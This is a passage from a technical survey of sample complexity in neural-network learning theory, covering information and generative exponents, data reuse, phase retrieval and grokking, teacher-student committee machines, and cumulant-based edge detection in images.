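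When the label takes only two values, transforming it can't help, because any function of the label only shifts and rescales it. The two exponents are then equal. Parity is an example, and *Repetita Iuvant* (Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues, 2024) lists sparse parities among the few functions that stay hard when training reuses data.

### Why a single pass needs about d^(k−1) examples

Suppose a single neuron learns u by one-pass gradient descent on the squared error, using each example once. In high dimensions, a random starting direction is almost perpendicular to u, with an overlap m that is typically about 1/√d, or 0.03 at d = 1,000. If g has information exponent k, the part of the loss that depends on m is proportional to m^k near the start, so its slope is proportional to m^(k−1). For He₃ at d = 1,000, that slope is about 0.001, ignoring constants.

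With learning rate η, each step moves the neuron toward u by about η × d^(−(k−1)/2) on average. It also moves the neuron randomly along u by about η, because the gradient from a single example is very noisy. As with parity, over T steps the average movement adds up to about ηT × d^(−(k−1)/2), while the random movement grows only to about η√T. The average movement is larger once √T exceeds d^((k−1)/2), so for k of 3 or more, T must be about d^(k−1), the same power as for a parity of k bits. For He₃ at d = 1,000, that is about a million examples.

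Most of those examples are used in the *search phase*, the early part of training when the weights have almost no overlap with u and the loss hardly changes. With k = 3, doubling the overlap makes the slope four times as steep. About half of the training is therefore over by the time the overlap has risen from 0.03 to 0.06, when m³ is still only 0.0002.

With k = 2, the overlap grows exponentially from the start, and about d log d examples are enough. With k = 1, it takes about d examples, because noise in all the other directions becomes the limiting factor. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath proved these rates in 2021 for a version of gradient descent that takes small steps and rescales the weights to length 1 after each step.

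Smoothing the loss by averaging it over nearby directions lowers the number of examples needed from d^(k−1) to about d^(k/2), or about 32,000 for He₃ at d = 1,000. Bruna and Hsu describe this as optimal among methods that use the label only in *correlational* queries, which are averages of the label times some function of the input. Gradient descent on the squared error resembles such a method because the label appears in its gradient only as a factor. The gradient never contains the label's sign or cube, so the cancellation in He₃ remains.

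### Using each example twice

If training uses the same example for two steps in a row, the label affects the neuron's weighted sum on the second step. Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024), in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit*, illustrate this with one neuron whose weights start at zero. The first step moves the weights to a multiple of y × x, where y is the label and x is the input. On the second step, the weighted sum is proportional to y times the squared length of x, and that squared length is close to d. With a learning rate of about 1/d, the weighted sum is therefore c × y for some moderate constant c.

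The second gradient then contains the term y × σ′(cy) × x, where σ′ is the slope of the neuron's response, so the label passes through a nonlinear function even though the loss is still the squared error. Expanding σ′ in powers gives terms in y², y³ and so on. For He₃, the square of the label has information exponent 2 and the cube has exponent 1, so the second step can contain a direct signal about u.

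The label transformation still affects how many examples are needed per dimension. Averaging the cubed label times the input takes about 110 examples per dimension to reach an overlap of 0.7, because a few enormous labels dominate the average. Averaging the label's sign times the input takes about five. Both requirements are proportional to d, but at d = 1,000 they are about 110,000 and 5,000 examples.

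Lee and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer can learn any polynomial g this way from about d examples, apart from logarithmic factors. For other functions with a generative exponent p of 2 or more, the guarantee is about d^(p−1) examples, which is the one-pass rate with the generative exponent in place of the larger one. Arnaboldi and colleagues independently showed that, for polynomials, repeating the gradient step on one example at a time achieves weak recovery with about d log² d examples. They point out that some practical optimizers do something similar. For example, sharpness-aware minimization takes a trial step, computes a new gradient on the same data at the trial weights, and uses that gradient for the real step.

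The table compares the methods on He₃. It leaves out constants and logarithms, which can be large.

| Method | Growth with d | At d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel methods that treat all directions alike | d³ | 1 billion |
| One pass on the squared error | d² | 1 million |
| One pass on a smoothed loss | d^1.5 | 32,000 |
| Each example used twice, with a large enough first step | d | 1,000 |
| Signs of labels times inputs, averaged | d | 1,000 (5,000 with the constant) |

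Lee and colleagues' proof requires an unusual training recipe. Training adjusts the hidden layer before the output layer, and the two training steps on each example must use different learning rates. The neurons' responses are sums of Hermite polynomials, and these sums can differ from one neuron to the next.

Their experiment was closer to ordinary practice. They trained a network of 1,024 standard ReLU neurons on He₃ with the squared error. When they ran 16,384 steps on one fixed training set, the network reached low test error with a number of examples roughly proportional to d. When they instead used fresh batches of eight examples, it did not achieve even weak recovery with on the order of d² examples.

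### Learning rate, loss and full batches

*From Information to Generative Exponent* (Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2025) shows that reusing data helps only if the first step is large enough. If the step is too small, the extra powers of the label in the update are too weak to matter, and the data requirement returns to the one-pass rate.

Their alternating method also transforms the label, while updating the neuron's input weights only once per example. Each example first updates the neuron's output weight, which then enters the gradient for the input weights on the same example, so the input-weight update contains the square of the label, y². For He₃, this method needs about d² or d/η² examples, whichever is smaller, where η is the learning rate of the output weight. At d = 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, it needs a million examples if η is 0.03 or less, 100,000 if η is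 0.1, and 1,000 if η is 1. In a simulation with a single neuron and d = 50, the number of examples needed stayed flat up to a critical learning rate and then fell in proportion to 1/η², as predicted.

Joshi, Misiakiewicz and Srebro showed in 2024 that one-pass training can also escape the limits of the information exponent if the loss is changed. With absolute error, for example, the gradient depends on the label only through whether the label is above or below the network's output. While the output is still close to zero, this is the label's sign, the same transformation that broke the cancellation in He₃.

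Theory does not yet show that using all the data at every step is at least as good as using each example twice. For full-batch training on the squared error with infinitesimally small steps, the best proven guarantees still depend on the information exponent. Tsiolis and colleagues find this puzzling and take it as a sign that step size matters. The proofs may also be too weak, since these guarantees only show how much data is enough.

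The function z² is a cleaner test of reuse because it is even, so its label is the same for u and −u. No function of the label can reveal a degree-1 signal, and both exponents are 2, so any benefit from reuse must come from something other than transformed labels. In *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD*, Kovačević, Ji and colleagues (2026) proved that full-batch training on z², with a loss that rewards agreement between output and label, fails when n is much smaller than d log d, so it has no scaling advantage over a single pass. It fails because a single input with an extreme label can pull the weights toward itself more strongly than the hidden direction does.

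Capping the quadratic function at large values removes this problem. Full-batch training then achieves weak recovery from a number of examples proportional to d, while one-pass training on the same capped function still needs about d log d examples at the learning rates covered by the known lower bound. Kovačević and colleagues proved that, with the squared error and small starting weights, full-batch training recovers u exactly from about d examples in about log d steps. The reduction in examples is a factor of about log d, which is only about 7 at d = 1,000, so the gain is modest compared with He₃.

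### Lower bounds for ordinary gradient descent

Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, proved that standard one-pass gradient descent needs about d^(k−1) examples to learn a target with information exponent k, or about d if k is 1. Many earlier lower bounds assumed worst-case noise, very small steps or weights of fixed length, none of which ordinary training has. The new proof doesn't use these assumptions, so the slow rate for a single pass is not a side effect of them.

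Barzilai and Shamir compare training with a random walk. While the weights' overlap with the hidden direction u is small, the gradient contains almost no information about u, and each step moves the weights in a nearly random direction. A random walk in d dimensions keeps an overlap of only about 1/√d with any fixed direction. They show that training behaves in much the same way until the weak signal has built up, provided that rare, extreme gradients do not dominate.

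The bound holds for Gaussian inputs, random starting weights and learning rates up to about 1/√d, far above the limit in the 2021 analysis. It covers networks with one hidden layer of standard neurons, such as ReLU, and a width up to any fixed power of d. A version for deeper networks requires d to be much larger than the width and assumes that the gradients stay well behaved. Both versions use a loss that decreases as the output and label agree more, and require a bounded target. He₃ is not bounded, and capping its labels would usually break the cancellation that makes it hard to learn. The function z² × exp(−z²) qualifies and has exponent 4.

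Barzilai and Shamir give another example of an SQ bound that is too pessimistic. If the label is one of d input bits, gradient descent on a suitable sparsely connected network finds the right bit in about log d steps. A version of the SQ bound for gradient-like queries predicts that the number of steps must grow as a power of d, because it assumes worst-case noise.

Their theorem on waves shows that a low information exponent does not guarantee easy learning. The target is the sine of a weighted sum of the inputs, and it oscillates rapidly because the weight vector has length √d instead of 1. Its information exponent is 1, but its degree-1 coefficient is exponentially small in d. A network with one hidden layer makes almost no progress in exp(d^(1/3)) steps, even if its neurons are sine waves. The exponent depends only on which coefficients are zero, but the amount of data needed also depends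 on how large the nonzero ones are.

### Are large exponents too fragile to matter?

An information exponent of 3 requires the weights of degrees 1 and 2 to be exactly zero. Real data would almost never satisfy this, so large exponents may not matter in practice.

Adding a small linear term to the target can reduce the number of examples needed. If we scale He₃ to have variance 1 and add a linear term εz, the information exponent drops to 1. The average of label times input then has a component of length ε along u, while the noise still has a length of about √(d/n), so about d/ε² examples are enough. This is less than d² once ε exceeds 1/√d, which is about 0.03 at d = 1,000. With ε = 0.1, the requirement falls from a million examples to 100,000. Gradient descent may need fewer still, because the cubic term drives learning once the linear term has raised the overlap. The threshold for ε shrinks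 as d grows, and is 0.001 at d = 1,000,000.

Large generative exponents are also sensitive to small changes in the function. For z² × exp(−z²), almost every possible label arises from two values of |z|, one below 1 and one above. Their contributions to the degree-2 signal cancel exactly for every label, so no transformation of the label can reveal that signal, and the generative exponent is 4. Changing the function to z² × exp(−1.1z²) breaks the cancellation and lowers both the information and generative exponents to 2.

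In *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026), Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues consider most functions with a generative exponent above 2 finely tuned, because they depend on delicate cancellations. Parity-like problems are the notable exception. They regard symmetry as a more natural source of difficulty. A function with no symmetry typically has generative exponent 1, and an even function typically has 2. In both cases, efficient algorithms need only a number of examples proportional to d. On this evidence, gaps that grow as a power of d should be rare outside parity-like problems.

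### How noise can keep a gap open

Defilippis and colleagues then show that a different gap can appear even in these easier problems. They take an even function σ and let the label be √λ × σ(z) plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, where λ is the signal-to-noise ratio. Their results describe the behavior as λ becomes small. The *noise sensitivity exponent* β is the smallest whole number for which σ(z)^β is correlated with z² − 1.

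They proved that the statistical threshold for weak recovery is a δ proportional to 1/λ, whatever β is. The algorithmic threshold is proportional to 1/λ^β. They used approximate message passing, an iterative method that is optimal among a broad class of gradient-like methods, to represent efficient algorithms. For He₄, the fourth Hermite polynomial, β is 2. If λ is 0.01 and d is 1,000, exhaustive search would need on the order of 100,000 examples and approximate message passing on the order of 10 million, ignoring constants.

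The gap appears because noise makes transforming the labels less effective. A function of the label can expose the degree-2 signal only by responding to differences between values of σ(z). When the noise is much larger than those differences, it smooths the function, leaving a series in powers of √λ × σ(z). If the first useful power is β, the signal has size λ^(β/2), and the number of examples needed grows as the inverse square of that, 1/λ^β. Exhaustive search avoids the problem by comparing the labels directly with σ along each candidate direction, which leaves a signal of size √λ.

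Most functions in practice have a β of 1 or 2. β is 1 whenever σ has a degree-2 part and 2 for most functions without one, including every such polynomial of degree below 20. Larger values again require a finely tuned σ. An even function with a generative exponent above 2 has an infinite β, so no number of examples proportional to d is enough for the efficient algorithm.

A gap with β = 2 also depends on a weight being zero, so the fragility argument applies here too, but less strongly. If σ has a small degree-2 part of weight ε, the formula behind the theorem gives an algorithmic threshold of roughly 1/(λε² + λ²). The efficient algorithm then needs at most about 1/ε² times as much data as exhaustive search, however noisy the labels are. When the noise is strong, this factor can reach about 100 for ε = 0.1 and about 1,000 for ε = 0.03, so a large gap can remain even if the weight is only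 close to zero.

Strong noise can also come from the structure of the label itself. Defilippis and colleagues study a label that is the sum of p functions σ, each with its own hidden direction. When a learner tries to find one direction, the other p − 1 functions act as noise, and λ is effectively 1/p. If σ is even, the efficient algorithm needs δ, the number of examples per input dimension, to be proportional to p^β to tell the directions apart, while a δ proportional to p is enough in principle. For p = 100 and β = 2, the algorithm needs a δ of about 10,000 instead of about 100.

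For functions that are not even, they predict a similar gap whenever β is greater than 1, using methods from statistical physics that are not fully rigorous. By their definition, ReLU has β = 1 and tanh has β = 2, so the gap should appear when learning the separate parts of a wide network of tanh neurons but not of ReLU neurons. All these results assume Gaussian inputs in the limit of very large d, and the results for sums then let p become large too.

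### What a network's failure says about the problem

Suppose a network trained in one pass on He₃ with d = 1,000 fails after 100,000 examples. The information exponent predicts this failure, but it comes from the training method, because multiplying each input by the sign of its label and averaging the results finds the direction from a few thousand examples. Using each example twice, raising the learning rate or changing the loss could make the same data set large enough. A high information exponent is therefore not evidence of a hard phase. To argue for one, researchers would need a generative exponent above 2, or strong noise together with a β above 1.

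Trained networks follow algorithmic thresholds only under some training recipes. On noise-free polynomials, networks that reuse data in the right way need a number of examples that scales with the same power of d as the best known algorithms. With a generative exponent of 4, reuse is guaranteed to work with about d³ examples, while the best efficient method needs about d². According to Tsiolis and colleagues, averaging gradients over slightly perturbed weights can also close that gap, but this is another change to the recipe.

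## How far trained networks fall short of the best known algorithms

The training recipe can change the power of d in the number of examples a network needs. Even when the power is right, the constant in front of it can be large. Phase retrieval is a good problem for measuring that constant because it has no hard phase. With noise-free labels, the statistical and algorithmic thresholds are both at δ = 0.5, so if a network needs more data than that, the cause is how it is trained.

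### One neuron on phase retrieval

Montanari and Wang trained a single neuron with a GeLU activation, a smooth relative of ReLU, to find the hidden direction u from labels y = z². They used full-batch gradient descent with the Huber loss, which is quadratic for errors up to 1 and linear beyond that, so no single example with a large label can dominate the gradient. The neuron started from a random weight vector of length 1 and trained for at most 1,000 steps at the best of several learning rates. They repeated this 60 times at each ratio of examples to dimensions, for d = 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000. They counted a run as a success if the final overlap with u was at least 0.5.

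At all four values of d, the success rate rose steeply from near 0 to near 100 percent around δ = 6. With a neuron whose response is 9(1 − exp(−s²/9)), where s is its weighted sum, the same rise occurred at about δ = 3.6. This response is close to s² when s is small and levels off at 9, so it resembles the target far more than GeLU does. Training with it still takes about seven times as much data as the best algorithm needs.

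The best algorithm here is a spectral method that Marco Mondelli and Montanari published in 2019. It builds a matrix from the examples and takes the leading eigenvector as its estimate of u. When the GeLU neuron started from this estimate instead of random weights, it needed only about a fifth as much data, or a δ of roughly 1.2. Most of the shortfall therefore comes from searching for the direction from a random start. Part of the remaining difference between 1.2 and 0.5 arises because the two figures use different criteria. Just above δ = 0.5, the spectral estimate has an overlap above zero, but well below the overlap of 0.5 that counts as success.

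Adding neurons also helped. Networks of five GeLU neurons switched from failure to success at a δ of about 3.5, although a run now counted as a success if any one of the five reached the required overlap. When the width grew with d, at one neuron per 100 dimensions, the threshold rose slightly. The largest of these networks had only 12 neurons, and nobody knows how far greater width would lower the threshold.

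Of the five explanations in the introduction, a failed training method clearly fits a neuron that fails at δ = 3, because the spectral method succeeds on the same examples.

### Fitting noise, then escaping

Training goes through two stages. Because z² is even, the first few gradients contain no signal about u, and the neuron's overlap with u stays near its tiny starting value. The training loss falls anyway, because the neuron adjusts to accidental features of the sample.

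What happens next depends on the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, at the point the neuron has reached. Each eigenvector of the Hessian is a direction in the space of weights, and its eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss along that direction. If the eigenvalue is negative, the loss bends downward on both sides, so gradient descent amplifies any small displacement in that direction. A neuron with a tiny overlap with u can therefore learn u if an eigenvector with a negative eigenvalue points partly along u.

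For one neuron, the Hessian is an average over the examples:

H = (1/n) × the sum of wᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ, with wᵢ = ℓ″σ′² + ℓ′σ″.

Here ℓ′ and ℓ″ are the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to the prediction, and σ′ and σ″ are those of the neuron's response. The first term of wᵢ is never negative. The second is negative when the prediction is below the label and the response curves upward. Examples with large labels tend to meet this condition, and they are the ones whose inputs have a large component along u. On average, the loss therefore bends downward more strongly along u than along other directions.

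With limited data, random variation hides this difference. The eigenvalues of all the uninformative directions spread into a band, which is wider when there are fewer examples per dimension. An eigenvalue separates from the bottom of the band only when δ is above a threshold, and its eigenvector then overlaps with u. Below that threshold, none of the lowest eigenvectors detectably overlaps with u.

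Montanari and Wang calculated this critical δ at successive points in training.

| Point in training | GeLU neuron | Capped quadratic neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first step | 4.35 | 2.0 |
| After 10 steps | 5.85 | 3.2 |
| Estimated limit | 6.05 | 3.6 |

The critical δ, and so the data requirement, rises during training. For a GeLU neuron at δ = 5, the Hessian starts with a direction of negative curvature that would lead toward u. Within ten steps, the critical δ has passed 5 and that direction is no longer visible. In simulations at this ratio, the neuron never found u. The early fit to noise raises the data requirement by about 40 percent for the GeLU neuron and 80 percent for the capped quadratic. This is probably because fitting an example shrinks its error, and the negative curvature depends on those errors.

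### A spectral method with poor label weights

The Hessian and the spectral method's matrix are both weighted averages of xᵢxᵢᵀ. The spectral method's designer can choose any weight for each label. In gradient descent, the loss, the response, the learning rate and the starting point determine the Hessian's weights, which nobody has tuned for finding u.

In the simplest case, a neuron's response is quadratic near zero and its starting weights are tiny, so its predictions are close to zero and wᵢ is proportional to the slope of the loss at a prediction of zero. For the Huber loss, this slope is minus the label, with the label capped at 1. When δ is only slightly above 0.5, the best weight is approximately 1 − 1/y. The table compares the two weights, with the sign of the Huber weight reversed so that u corresponds to the largest eigenvalue in both cases.

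| Label y | Size of z | Weight from the Huber loss | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 | −99 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.75 |

An input with a label of 0.01 is almost perpendicular to u, which is strong evidence against any direction close to that input. The best weights rely heavily on this evidence, but gradient descent barely uses it. A label of 1 is exactly average and gives little information about u, yet the Huber loss gives it as much weight as a label of 4. The standard formula for the leading eigenvector of such matrices gives a threshold of about 2.1 for the capped weights, four times the optimum. This is close to the 2.0 in the earlier table for the capped quadratic neuron before training, even though that neuron starts with larger weights.

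The GeLU neuron has two further disadvantages. Its weights wᵢ also depend on its own weighted sum, which is unrelated to u at the start and so adds noise. The term ℓ″σ′² increases the curvature, which makes it harder to get the direction of negative curvature that the neuron needs. Montanari and Wang conclude that gradient descent will in general need a larger δ than the best spectral method, since its weights would match the best ones only by coincidence.

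The proof covers only part of this account. Montanari and Wang proved that gradient descent learns nothing about u in any fixed number of steps as d grows, and that the Hessian at any fixed step has an informative negative direction only above the critical δ. Physicists had reached similar conclusions in 2020 with non-rigorous methods. A rigorous proof is difficult because the Hessian and the neuron's weights depend on the same examples. Some earlier proofs avoided this by computing the Hessian on fresh data. The long-run threshold also depends on the assumption that the early stage settles down, and the figure of 6.05 comes from extrapolating 25 calculated steps.

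The argument linking the Hessian to success is heuristic. Escaping along a negative direction takes a number of steps proportional to log d, because the overlap starts at 1/√d and grows by a roughly constant factor per step. The proofs cover only a fixed number of steps, so they don't cover the escape. The main evidence for the link is that the predicted thresholds match the simulations for two quite different neurons. The theory also requires a loss with a bounded slope. With the squared error and unbounded labels, the band of eigenvalues can have no lower edge, in which case an informative eigenvalue cannot separate from it.

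### Grokking in the same model

The two stages produce a simple form of grokking. At first the training loss falls while the test loss stays near its initial value. Later the neuron learns u, and the gap between the two losses closes. Montanari and Wang showed this with a GeLU neuron at d = 5,000 and a learning rate of 0.5.

| δ | Training examples | When the neuron finds u |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25,000 | Never |
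| 10 | 50,000 | About 300 steps |
| 15 | 75,000 | About 100 steps |
| 17.5 | 87,500 | About 80 steps |
| 50 | 250,000 | Quickly, with almost no gap between the losses |

The delay grows near the threshold because the informative eigenvalue has only just separated from the band. At d = 5,000, a random start has an overlap of about 0.014, which has to grow about seventyfold to reach 1. At this learning rate, the overlap would grow by 5 percent per step if the eigenvalue stayed at −0.1, and would reach 1 in 87 steps. With a constant eigenvalue of −0.03, it would grow by 1.5 percent per step and take 286 steps. These eigenvalues are illustrative, but a moderate change in curvature like this can produce the range of delays in the table.

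Stopping training early can therefore make it look as though a neuron has too little data. At δ = 10, a run that ended after 100 steps would show a falling training loss and no progress on the test examples, much like a run at δ = 5. More training would solve the problem at δ = 10 but not at δ = 5.

Grokking fades when data is plentiful because the neuron escapes faster and overfits less beforehand. A neuron with d weights can't fit much noise in a sample of 50d examples. The training and test losses then fall almost together. Grokking, with its early overfitting and late success, also appeared with ReLU and the capped quadratic.

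### What this explains about modular arithmetic

Alethea Power and four colleagues first reported grokking in 2022, in small transformers trained on part of a table, such as the table for addition modulo a prime number. The networks soon reproduced that part perfectly, while their answers for the rest stayed near chance. Much later, sometimes after thousands of times as many steps, they began to answer the rest correctly.

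In the phase retrieval model, the delay before generalization grows as the amount of data shrinks toward the minimum that works. Power and colleagues found the same pattern in their experiments, as did Edelman and colleagues in networks learning parity. This suggests that grokking tends to occur just above a training threshold, whatever sets that threshold.

The mechanism probably doesn't carry over to modular arithmetic, where the network fits its training examples almost perfectly before grokking begins. The single GeLU neuron never fits its training data, because it cannot represent z², and its training loss levels off at about 0.6 even after it has found u. All the negative curvature comes from terms that contain ℓ′, which is close to zero when the fit is almost perfect. The modular arithmetic network therefore has almost no direction of negative curvature to escape along.

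Something else must then slowly move the weights. Weight decay is a natural candidate, since it keeps acting after the training error has vanished, and Power and colleagues found it especially helpful. The phase retrieval experiments had no weight decay. They also used Gaussian inputs, whereas modular arithmetic uses pairs of symbols from a finite table, and a transformer has several layers that change together. Montanari and Wang cite the original experiments as an example of grokking but do not model them.

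Researchers could test the theory on modular arithmetic by measuring the Hessian during the plateau, for training sets above and below the size the network needs to eventually generalize. A direction of negative curvature that appears only for the larger sets and points toward the eventual solution would support the same explanation. Given the argument above, researchers would probably find no such direction once the training loss is close to zero.

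### Committee machines

Training a network can waste a lot of data on phase retrieval, a problem that other methods solve easily. To test whether trained networks also fail where efficient algorithms do, researchers need a problem with a real hard phase. One source of such problems is the *teacher-student* setup, in which a network with random weights, the teacher, labels random inputs, and a second network, the student, learns from those labels.

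*The committee machine* (Aubin, Maillard and colleagues, 2018) studies a teacher network with K hidden units. Each unit outputs +1 or −1, depending on which side of a plane through the origin the input lies, and the label is the majority output. The student is given the teacher's architecture and the distribution of its weights, and has to recover the weights themselves.

With little data, the hidden units of even the best possible student all end up alike. Above a critical δ, the student *specializes*, meaning that each of its hidden units aligns with a different unit of the teacher. Physicists had derived this transition long before with non-rigorous methods, and Aubin and colleagues proved the underlying formula under one technical assumption.

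Specialization is difficult because the label stays the same if two hidden units swap places. Montanari and Wang's analysis covers such symmetries. If a label depends symmetrically on z₁ and z₂, training typically learns the direction of their sum within a few steps. The direction of their difference is hard to learn for the same reason as u in phase retrieval, because every label fits a difference of either sign equally well. The student therefore learns the average of the units first and has to separate them later.

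For large K, Aubin and colleagues found a large hard phase. When δ is a large enough multiple of K, the lowest possible error is about 1.25K/δ, so doubling the data halves it. Approximate message passing, again used as a proxy for the best efficient algorithm, doesn't specialize in this range, and its error levels off well above zero however large δ/K gets.

This gap rests on the belief that no polynomial-time method does better than approximate message passing on such problems. In support, Aubin and colleagues point out that gradient-based and spectral methods had not beaten message passing in any earlier model where the student is given a description of how the teacher was built, even when the student network was larger than necessary. They also note that a hard phase implies bad local minima in the loss, where training can get stuck, but that such minima alone don't prove a hard phase,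 because message passing can succeed in spite of them.

### Wide and multi-layer teachers

In the classical committee machine, K stays fixed while d grows, so the network is narrow compared with its input. *Statistical physics of deep learning* (Barbier, Camilli et al., 2025) analyzes teachers whose width grows in proportion to d. The number of weights is then proportional to d², and so is the number of examples needed to learn them. For example, with d = 200 and 100 hidden neurons, the first layer has 20,000 weights, and a training set of 3d² examples has 120,000 examples, or a δ of 600.

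The student has the same architecture as the teacher. The label is a weighted sum of the responses of the teacher's hidden neurons, plus noise, and it has a linear part, a quadratic part and a remainder. With this much data, an ideal student learns the linear part perfectly. It can also learn the quadratic part gradually, without identifying any of these neurons. The remainder looks like noise until the student specializes.

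For a tanh network, the quadratic part is zero, so the error of the ideal student, which has unlimited computing power, stays constant until the number of examples reaches the specialization threshold, then drops suddenly. For a ReLU network, the error falls gradually before the threshold because there is a quadratic part to learn.

The threshold also depends on the output weights, which determine how strongly each neuron affects the label. If these weights are all equal, the neurons specialize together. If they take two different sizes, the neurons with larger weights specialize first and account for most of the improvement, and the others specialize only with more data. If the weights vary continuously, the theory predicts an infinite series of transitions. In networks with two hidden layers, the layer nearer the input specializes first, and learning a deeper teacher takes more data.

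### Where standard optimizers stall

Barbier and colleagues then tested whether practical methods reach the specialized solution. These included Adam, a common form of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight, and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which simulates a particle moving over the loss surface to sample weights with probability proportional to how well they explain the data. They also extended a polynomial-time algorithm that combines a spectral method with message passing.

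When Hamiltonian Monte Carlo started at the teacher's own weights, it stayed near them and achieved the low error of the specialized solution. When it started from random weights, its error fell quickly to the theoretical level for an unspecialized student, then plateaued. One test used a ReLU teacher with output weights of two sizes and 3d² examples, where d is the dimension, and another used a tanh teacher with equal output weights and 2.5d² examples. In both, escaping the plateau took much longer as d grew, and Barbier and colleagues report that the time increases exponentially with d.

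Adam behaved similarly. *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation*, an earlier 2025 paper from the same group, measured Adam's delay by choosing the best batch size for each d and training until the average test loss fell below the unspecialized level. Networks that got this far went on to approach the specialized solution. Before that, the test loss stayed at about twice the error that the theory gives for an unspecialized student. The factor of two is expected, because the theoretical error is for the averaged predictions of many sampled networks, while Adam produces only one network. A follow-up, *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (2025), reports that Adam and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo reached the specialized solution only when the label noise was fairly small.

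When the teacher's hidden weights were all +1 or −1 and its output weights took only a few values, the sampling method for such weights specialized only if it started from the teacher's weights.

These experiments are the best evidence so far that standard training can fail where efficient algorithms in general fail. The known polynomial-time method, a spectral and message-passing algorithm, reaches the same unspecialized solution at which the optimizers plateau. In phase retrieval, by contrast, there is a large gap between the optimizers and the best known polynomial-time method.

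But the evidence for a hard phase is still indirect. Barbier and colleagues say the failures are probably due to a statistical-computational gap, and their theory describes the solutions rather than the training process. Nobody has proved that the spectral and message-passing algorithm is the best possible. The simulations also cover a limited range of d, so an exponential increase is hard to distinguish from a steep power law. The student was always the same width as the teacher. Extra neurons lowered the data requirement in both parity and phase retrieval, so a wider student might escape the plateau sooner.

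The result also depends on the teacher's output weights. The clear failures occurred when these weights took only a few distinct values. When they were drawn from a Gaussian distribution, the tests gave no clear evidence of hardness, and Barbier and colleagues call for larger experiments. The Gaussian case is more realistic because the output weights of a trained network vary continuously. It may be easier because the neurons with the largest output weights stand out and can specialize first, which leaves less unexplained variation for the rest.

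Barbier and colleagues extended the theory to correlated Gaussian inputs, and its predictions also held when they used images of handwritten digits as inputs. The labels still came from a random teacher network, not from the digits shown, so this test covers realistic inputs but not a realistic task.

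## Whether natural images contain a hard phase

The most studied candidate for a hard phase in natural images is the statistical pattern that edges create. A simplified theoretical model of this pattern has a wide statistical-computational gap.

### Cumulants and edge filters

Statisticians describe a data distribution by its *cumulants*. The first cumulant is the mean, and the second is the covariance, which measures how each pair of variables varies together. *Higher-order cumulants* measure correlations among three or more variables that the pairs don't reveal. For example, if two independent variables are each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and a third is their product, then no two of the three are correlated, but the product of all three is always +1. In Gaussian data, all the higher-order cumulants are zero, so the mean and covariance determine the whole distribution.

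For a single variable with mean 0 and variance 1, the fourth cumulant, also called *excess kurtosis*, is the average of the variable's fourth power minus 3. It is zero for a Gaussian variable and large for one that is usually near zero but occasionally extreme. Suppose an edge detector gives no response on 90 percent of image patches, and its response on the rest is Gaussian with variance 10. Across all patches, the response has variance 1 and excess kurtosis 27.

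*Independent component analysis* (ICA) searches for such directions by finding the weighted sum of the inputs whose distribution is furthest from Gaussian, as measured by a *contrast function* such as excess kurtosis. The standard procedure first *whitens* the data, which gives every direction the same variance and removes all correlations between pairs of inputs. Principal component analysis (PCA), which looks for the directions of largest variance, finds nothing in whitened data.

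On image patches, PCA produces waves that span the whole patch, while ICA produces *Gabor filters*, small striped patterns that respond to an edge at one place and angle. *Emergence of unique hues from sparse coding of color in natural scenes* (2026) attributes the difference to heavy tails (rare but very large values). The covariance doesn't show which directions have heavy tails, but ICA and the related method of sparse coding align with those directions.

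Image networks develop similar filters in their first layer. Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025), in *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, trained three convolutional networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The excess kurtosis of the first-layer responses started near zero and rose sharply between about 1,000 and 10,000 training steps. Gabor filters appeared in one of the networks, AlexNet, at the same time. The networks were trained with labels and ICA uses none, so they may not be doing the same calculation, but both find directions in which images are strongly non-Gaussian.

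Higher-order cumulants also matter for recognizing images. *Learning from higher-order correlations, efficiently* (Székely, Bardone and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment by Maria Refinetti and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a set of small color images in ten classes. Removing each class's higher-order cumulants from the training images lowered the test accuracy of several deep networks by up to 65 percentage points.

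### The spiked cumulant model

The *spiked cumulant model* reduces the problem to one hidden direction v. In every direction perpendicular to v, the data are Gaussian noise. Along v, each example is a random sign, +1 or −1, times a signal strength, plus noise. Whitening then gives v the same variance as every other direction. At one signal strength that Ricci, Bardone and Goldt used in simulations, the whitened values along v cluster around +0.97 and −0.97 with a standard deviation of 0.25, and their excess kurtosis is about −1.8.

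The excess kurtosis along a direction with overlap m with v is m⁴ times its value along v. For grayscale patches of 16 by 16 pixels, d is 256, so a random direction has an overlap of about 1/16 and an excess kurtosis of only about 0.00003 in magnitude. The table shows how much data different methods need to find v, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

| Method | Growth with d | Examples at d = 256 |
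|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | d | 256 |
| Best known efficient methods | d² | 65,536 |
| Plain one-pass gradient descent | d³ | 16.8 million |
| FastICA from a random start | d⁴ | 4.3 billion |

FastICA, the most widely used ICA algorithm, updates its direction using averages over the whole data set. Because the signal appears only in the fourth cumulant (an information exponent of 4), the first update has a component along v of about (1/√d)³. The total sampling noise has a length of about √(d/n). After FastICA rescales the update to length 1, its overlap with v is about √n/d², which is large only if n is around d⁴. With fewer than d³ examples, the noise along v alone exceeds the signal. At d = 256 and n = d², that noise is about 16 times larger than the signal.

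In a simulation with d = 50, FastICA's overlap with v stayed near that of a random direction when each step used 2,500 new examples (d²). With 6.25 million per step (d⁴), it found v within a few steps. Gradient descent can find v with d³ examples because its many small steps let the overlap build up.

The hard phase covers only sample sizes between d and d². FastICA's failures above d² come from the algorithm, since a special starting point lets it succeed with about d² examples. Smoothing the loss lets one-pass gradient descent do the same if the contrast function is excess kurtosis, but it doesn't improve the scaling for the two contrast functions that practitioners usually prefer.

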